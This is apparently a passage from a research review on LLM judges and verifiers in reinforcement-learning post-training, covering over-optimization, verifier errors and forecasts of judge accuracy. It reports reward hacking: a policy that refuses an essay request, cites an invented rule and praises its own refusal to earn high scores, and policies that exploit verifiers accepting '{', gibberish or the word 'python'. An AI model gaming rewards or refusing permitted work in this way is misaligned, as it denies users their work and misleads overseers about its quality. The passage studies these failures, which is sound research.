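A second judge, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, compared 80 pairs of stories by 4B policies. It preferred the policy trained with the answer-only judge in 42 pairs, or 52.5%, with a 95% interval of 42% to 63%. That included 17 of 40 pairs (42.5%) with 4B judges and 25 of 40 (62.5%) with 14B judges. The gold evaluator's Elo gaps imply higher win rates of about 69% and 82%, respectively, although those gaps are uncertain too. The second judge was also from the Qwen family, and no person rated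 any of the stories.

Creative writing has no answer key, so nothing outside the models can show whether a higher gold rating means a better story. With a 4B policy and a 4B judge, 94% of the answer-only policy's stories at its peak began with the same line. A human reader would surely mind this, but the stories still earned high gold ratings.

### High gold scores from bad answers

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, Meta, March 2026) reached the opposite ranking. The team trained Qwen3 judges to imitate GPT-OSS 120B, their gold evaluator, on general requests. The judges scored single answers from 0 to 9. Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge ended in over-optimization. Larger judges raised the peak and delayed the decline, as in 2022, but did not prevent it.

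The results with reasoning judges depended on how the judges were trained. Some first learned to copy the gold evaluator's written reasoning and then went through reinforcement learning, while others had only reinforcement learning. Agreement in the table is corrected for chance, and 100 is perfect.

| Judge | Agreement with the gold evaluator | Policies' gold scores late in training |
|---|---|---|
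| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with written criteria for each request | 89.7 | Fell |
| 8B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Fell |
| 4B, reasoning, copied reasoning first | 85.9 | Rose |
| 8B, reasoning, copied reasoning first | 89.3 | Rose |

Static agreement did not predict which judges succeeded. The judge with the highest agreement failed, and the one with the lowest succeeded. This is evidence against the idea that judges with equally good test results are equally robust, at least when they are trained in different ways. The difference in training may also explain part of the conflict with the creative-writing study, whose reasoning judges were trained by reinforcement learning alone, the method that failed here.

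However, the rising gold scores did not mean that the policy's answers were better. When a user asked for an essay of at least 350 words on which habits to change to become successful, the policy, an 8B Llama model, refused, cited an invented rule against such essays, and added a note praising the refusal. It responded this way in all 100 examples that the researchers read. GPT-OSS 120B gave these replies high scores, even after the researchers changed its instructions several times to stop the trick. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, judged by GPT-4.1, the same policy beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

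Gao and colleagues had warned that their formulas might fail once policies could manipulate a reward model. In this case, an 8B policy learned to manipulate a judge half its size, and the same manipulation also worked on the much larger gold evaluator. A gold evaluator cannot reveal a proxy's mistakes when it makes the same ones, and this limitation applies to every result so far in this section.

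### Tasks with checkable answers

Mathematics and programming avoid that problem because a reference answer or a set of tests can stand in for the gold evaluator. But no comparable grid of judge and policy sizes seems to exist for these tasks, nor does a fitted gain per doubling. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifier errors in training, published up to September 2026, and describes neither. The existing evidence is mostly comparisons between two or three verifiers.

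In programming, training with the larger judge produced a much better policy. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8B Qwen3 policy to write short Python programs. A judge read each program and predicted which tests it would pass, without running them. The table shows the policy's average score on new problems, for which the researchers ran the tests.

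| Source of the reward | Best score | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.487 | – |
| 4B judge | 0.704 | 0.652 |
| 30B judge | 0.871 | 0.869 |
| Running the tests | 0.900 | 0.884 |

With the 4B judge, the reward kept rising while the real score fell. The 30B judge is a mixture of experts that uses only about 3 billion parameters at a time, so it needs no more compute per token than the 4B judge. The evidence is thin because there was only one training run per judge and 90 test problems. The two models also differ in more than size, and each judge's accuracy was measured only on programs written by the policy it trained.

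In one mathematics study, a more accurate verifier produced a worse policy. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used a program to compare each answer with the answer key, and a 1.5B language model to recheck the answers the program rejected. Fine-tuning this model for verification raised the share of correct answers it accepted from 49% to 62%, and its precision from 0.68 to 0.73. But the policy's best average score over six mathematics benchmarks was 57.3 with the original model, 55.6 with the fine-tuned one, and 55.0 with the program alone.

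After about 450 training steps, the policy was exploiting the fine-tuned verifier, which accepted a single "{" or a long string of gibberish as correct. The policy's reward rose sharply while the true share of correct answers collapsed. With a 3B verifier that gave its verdict without written reasoning, rewards stayed within 0.004 of the true ones throughout training. This fits the creative-writing result better than Meta's.

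Size gave only partial protection against these tricks. Huang and colleagues tested 13 kinds of fake answer on models with up to 72 billion parameters. The general 72B Qwen2.5 model accepted 1.2% of the fake answers on average, but the 72B math version accepted 12.0%. One kind, which presented a fake answer as an explanation, succeeded 16.6% of the time against the 32B model and never against the 14B one.

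### Why error rates say so little

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the kind of error a verifier makes matters more than how often it errs. In theory, random errors multiply the learning signal by 2 × balanced accuracy − 1, the same factor by which they shrink the measured gap between two models. A verifier that is right 80% of the time on both correct and wrong answers keeps 60% of the signal, so the policy should mostly learn more slowly.

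Plesner and colleagues show that even when errors are random, their effect depends on how they are distributed. Their training method compares a group of answers to the same problem and reinforces the better ones. When they reversed all the test results in a randomly chosen 10% of groups, the policy's best score was 0.891, close to the 0.900 without errors. When they reversed 10% of individual test results instead, the best score was 0.854. Reversing a whole group reverses its effect on training, but the other groups outweigh it, whereas scattered errors change which answers within a group look best.

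Errors that the policy can trigger are far more dangerous. Gupta and Joshi describe an arithmetic experiment in which the verifier wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python". The policy learned to include the word, and its accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct verifier. Hardly any arithmetic answers in an ordinary test set would contain that word, so the flaw would barely affect the verifier's accuracy on that set.

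Static accuracy can still rule out the worst verifiers. In one reviewed study, judges with at most 81% accuracy left the policy worse than before training, while those with at least 92% improved it. Above that level, extra accuracy may add little. A verifier far more accurate than a standard answer-matching program improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring a verifier's false positives and false negatives on the policy's own answers at both the start and end of training, and testing it separately on answers designed to deceive it.

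## Can the accuracy of future judges be forecast?

Researchers have fitted scaling laws to judges and reward models but have not tested those laws on larger models left out of the fit. Similar tests on generators suggest that a forecast can be accurate to within a few percentage points if the new model is not too far beyond the ones used for the fit. The accuracy of judges is harder to forecast because it also depends on which models write the answers they check.

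### A fair test of a forecast

A high R² shows only that a scaling law describes the models it was fitted to. To test whether it can predict, researchers fit it to smaller models, use it to predict the performance of a larger one and report the error.

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) applies this test to a law for models trained first on text and then by reinforcement learning. The models came in four main sizes, from 20 to 680 million parameters. The researchers removed every run of one size, refitted the whole law to the other three sizes and predicted the missing runs. Removing the largest size tests extrapolation to larger models, while removing a middle size tests only interpolation. The researchers expect the error in their predictions for 1 and 2 billion parameters to be at least as large as the error when the largest size was removed.

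Scaling laws can accurately predict a language model's loss on runs that were not used to fit them. The law in *InfoLaw* (2026) predicted the loss of such runs with an average error of 0.15% and a maximum of 0.96%. These runs included models with up to 7 billion parameters and new mixtures of training data. Accuracy on benchmarks is harder to predict.

### How well forecasts work for generators

When Krajewski and colleagues predicted accuracy at up to 6.7 times the fitted compute, their average error was 2.0 points, but the error varied widely between benchmarks. It was 0.5 points on SciQ, a set of science questions, and 5.6 points on GSM8K. They had excluded runs that scored less than 5 points above chance because those scores were noisy. A more flexible formula had a slightly larger average error, 2.5 points, but was more accurate on six of the twelve benchmarks, so neither formula is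 a safe choice for a new benchmark.

In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) measured how far ahead such forecasts are reliable. They used Pythia, a family of eight open models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and predicted the pass rate of the model trained with the most compute from those trained with less. The pass rate is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is right. On GSM8K, forecasts from training compute were reliable when the fit included models with at least about a hundredth of the target's compute. Forecasts for 10,000 attempts per problem needed models with at least about a thirtieth of the target's compute.

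Even then, the error for a single attempt was about 10% of the negative logarithm of the pass rate. An error of that size gives a forecast of 47% or 54% when the true pass rate is 50%, and 3.7% or 6.7% when it is 5%, which is a large miss relative to the true value.

Forecasts fail completely when the small models score close to zero, because there is no trend to extend. Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, got around this by giving the models help. One method shows the model the first part of a worked solution, and another shows the whole solution with some of the words hidden. In a third, a stronger model that has seen the solution influences the choice of each token. The researchers then fit accuracy to model scale and the amount of help together:

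accuracy = max(F, L + (A − L)·sigmoid(b₁·C + b₂·H + b₃)),

where C is the logarithm of compute or parameter count and H is the amount of help. F is the score of models too weak to make progress, and L and A are the lower and upper limits of the S-curve. Setting H to zero gives the forecast for the ordinary benchmark.

They fitted this law to models trained with at most 10^20 operations and used the third method to forecast the GSM8K score of a model trained with 10^23. The forecast was within 3 points of the true score of 25.9%. An ordinary S-curve fitted to the same models gave a forecast 13 points too low. Across several model families and benchmarks, the median error was 4.3 points with simpler hints or the third method, and 21 points without hints. In the worst case, the ordinary curve predicted nearly 100% for a 32B model that scored 12%.

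The method needs a worked solution to every problem, and it can be sensitive to noise. Van Adrichem and colleagues trained extra copies of most of the smaller models and averaged their scores. When they used only the original copies, the third method's average error rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points. They did not test judges, but small judges often score near chance, which poses a similar problem. Part of a reference solution could serve as the hint for judges too.

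Forecasts also get worse when the new model comes from a different family. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a small neural network on records of many training runs. Given the first 20% of a new run, the network predicted later accuracy on 66 tasks with an average error of 2.0 points. A logistic formula had an error of 3.6 points, even when given the run's true future loss. The formula's error was about four times as large on new model families as on new runs of familiar models.

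The network also gives a range for each forecast. Its 80% ranges contained the true accuracy 77.6% of the time, so they were only slightly too narrow. The fitted laws for judges have no comparable check.

### Which judge studies made predictions?

Most fitted laws for judges describe the same runs that researchers used to fit them. Examples are the 2022 formula from Bai and colleagues and the Elo formula from Raychev and colleagues.

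Dou and colleagues fitted POLAR's power law to five reward models with at most 1 billion parameters, then released versions with 1.8 and 7 billion. With N counted in individual parameters, the law predicts losses of 0.364 and 0.343 for these two, but the researchers did not compare either model with the fit. The comparison would have been hard to interpret anyway, because the released models were trained on 0.94 and 3.6 trillion tokens, while those in the scaling experiment were trained on at most 54 billion.

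Some studies made real predictions, but not about larger judges. Gao and colleagues tested their best-of-N formula on larger numbers of answers, but with the same reward models. Liu's jury formula requires the measured accuracy of the panel's members, so it can't be used for models that do not exist yet.

Zhou and colleagues tested predictions on new problems with existing models. On half of the problems, they measured a verifier's balanced accuracy on answers from Gemma 2 generators with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. The generator for which this accuracy was highest was also the most efficient choice on the other half. This can help a developer choose between existing models.

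Published results also allow a rough test of forecasting accuracy from model size. The table uses the Qwen3.5 judges from *JudgeProfile*. The predictions come from a log-linear fit to the 2B, 4B and 9B models, extended first by total parameters and then by active parameters.

| Held-out judge | Actual accuracy | Predicted from total parameters | Predicted from active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
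| 27B | 70.8% | 72.4% | 72.4% |
| 122B (10B active) | 69.0% | 79.8% | 67.5% |
| 397B (17B active) | 69.1% | 85.5% | 70.1% |

A fit on active parameters predicts all three scores to within 2 points, while a fit on total parameters misses the largest model's score by 16. This is encouraging, but 10 and 17 billion active parameters are not far beyond the 9 billion in the fit. The result also depends on leaving out the 0.8B model, which scored below 50%. Including it raises the prediction for the 27B model to 77.1%, which is 6.3 points too high. A real forecast should settle such choices in advance, because it is easy to make the right one after seeing the scores.

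The fit does not carry over to other model families. It underestimates the accuracy of the Gemma 4 model with 4 billion active parameters by about 6 points.

### A forecast in two steps

Without a series of judges to fit a trend to, a developer could predict how many problems a future model will solve, then convert that prediction into an estimate of the model's accuracy as a judge.

For the second step, the results of Zhou and colleagues on medium-difficulty mathematics problems put balanced accuracy at roughly 0.70 for a model that solves 50% of the problems and roughly 0.75 for one that solves 80%. On a straight line between these two results, each extra 10 percentage points of problems solved adds 1.7 percentage points of balanced accuracy.

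For the first step, suppose that today's model solves 50% of these problems and that its accuracy follows the S-curve of Krajewski and colleagues with an exponent of 0.2. The forecast is then:

| Training compute, relative to today | Problems solved | Balanced accuracy as a judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.700 |
| 6.7 | 62% | 0.720 |
| 100 | 76% | 0.743 |

The second step turns an error in forecasting solving ability into a smaller error in balanced accuracy. If the forecast of solving ability at 6.7 times the compute is off by 5.6 points, as it was for GSM8K, the balanced accuracy forecast is off by 0.9 points. But the predicted gain is only 2.0 points, so the true gain could be anywhere from 1.1 to 3.0 points, before counting any error in the second step.

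That second error could be just as large, since models that solve problems equally well can differ as judges. Krajewski and colleagues warn about two-step forecasts in their own field, where predicting loss from compute and then accuracy from loss compounds the errors of both steps. They found that predicting accuracy directly from compute worked better. For judges, the direct method would require training and testing a series of models of increasing size.

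### Where the two-step forecast fails

The straight line does not hold on hard problems, where balanced accuracy levels off. If the slope had been the same as on medium problems, Qwen3-32B would have scored about 3 points higher than Qwen2.5-72B on hard problems, but the two were about equal.

A forecast that accuracy will stay flat could also be wrong. Even the best verifiers in the study solved no more than about 60% of these problems, so the data cannot show how well a model that solves 90% would judge them. If judging such problems reliably takes some minimum solving ability, as Zhou and colleagues suggest, accuracy could start to rise again in models stronger than any they tested. More generally, as a model's general capability grows, its performance at overseeing other models may stay flat until it can do the task, then rise linearly, then level off once more capability stops helping.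 A curve fitted to models in one of these three phases would not predict performance in the next.

Wrong labels also make it harder to forecast the scores of the best judges. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96.4% on JudgeBench, equivalent to about 13 mistakes on 350 pairs. If 7 of the labels were wrong, a judge that made no mistakes would score 98%. A forecast of 99% would then mean that future judges will share some of the labelers' errors. The S-curve in the table above rises towards 100%, but Krajewski and colleagues also describe a version with a lower ceiling.

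The two-step forecast fails most when the generator changes. It assumes that the judge will keep checking the same kinds of answers, but developers usually want future judges to check future models. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B's true negative rate was 0.68 on solutions by Llama 3.1 8B and 0.17 on solutions by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Even if its true positive rate rose from 0.7 to 1 at the same time, its balanced accuracy would fall from 0.69 to 0.585. This loss would be more than twice the gain forecast above for a hundredfold increase in compute.

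A new verifier that accepts every correct solution would need a true negative rate of 0.38 to get back to 0.69 on the stronger generator. It would therefore have to catch more than twice as many mistakes as the old verifier.

The comparison is only rough, because these two generators are far apart in ability and the true negative rates come from different problems than the two-step forecast does. A better forecast would include the strength of both the generator and the verifier. It could start from the results Zhou and colleagues published for every pairing of 15 generators and 15 verifiers, though they did not fit a law to them. A useful test would be to fit one to the weaker models' results and predict how well the strongest verifiers judge the strongest generators' answers.

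Fine-tuned judges face the same problem, because their training examples come from existing generators. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "future-proofing" for a judge's ability to handle responses from newer generators.

### How many human labels can a judge save?

Any forecast of a judge's accuracy has to be checked against human labels. These are expensive, so developers often have a judge grade many of a model's answers and have people label a small random sample of them. They use the sample to estimate the judge's bias and correct for it.

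*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting the judge's bias can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

A simple case shows where the factor of two comes from. Assume that every answer is either right or wrong, that the human labels are correct, and that the judge's verdicts are free and unlimited. Let ρ be the correlation between the verdicts and the truth. With the best linear correction, people need to label only a fraction 1 − ρ² of the answers they would have to label without a judge.

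Now suppose that the model gets a share e of the questions wrong, where e is less than one half, and that the same share of the judge's verdicts are wrong. The judge is most useful if it catches every mistake and all its own errors are false alarms. Half of the answers it rejects are then correct, and

1 − ρ² = 1/(2·(1 − e)).

This approaches one half as e approaches zero but never goes below it. The table applies the calculation to a model that is right 90% of the time. The last column gives the number of labels needed with a judge to match the precision of 1,000 labels without one.

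| Judge's accuracy | Mistakes caught, per 100 | Correct answers rejected, per 900 | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 50 | 802 |
| 90%, best case | 100 | 100 | 556 |
| 98% | 90 | 10 | 210 |

A judge that is clearly more accurate than the model it evaluates can save most of the labels that evaluation would otherwise need. A judge that is only as accurate as the model saves at most 44% of them, and about 20% if it misses half of the model's mistakes. Dorner and colleagues also found that the savings in practice were smaller than the theoretical limit.

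The limit matters most for the newest models, since there may be no judge more accurate than they are. It matters less on hard benchmarks, because if a model answers only 60% of the questions correctly, a judge may well be right more often than that, and the limit then does not apply. The limit also applies only to estimates that correct the judge's bias. Someone who accepts the bias doesn't need any labels, but won't know how wrong the result is.

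*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) studies how to find the best few items in a list, not how to measure accuracy. Correcting a cheap judge's bias could cost less for this task than using a frontier judge, but only the frontier judge found all of the best items.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses the judge's true positive and false positive rates to estimate a generator's accuracy. Reliable outside knowledge of these rates could reduce the number of labels needed, but rates measured on an older generator may be badly wrong for a new one. Suppose a new generator is right 80% of the time, and the judge accepts all of its correct answers but rejects only 17% of its wrong ones. The judge then accepts 96.6% of the answers. A developer who assumes that the judge still rejects 68% of wrong answers, as it did with the older generator, would estimate the new generator's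 accuracy at 95%.
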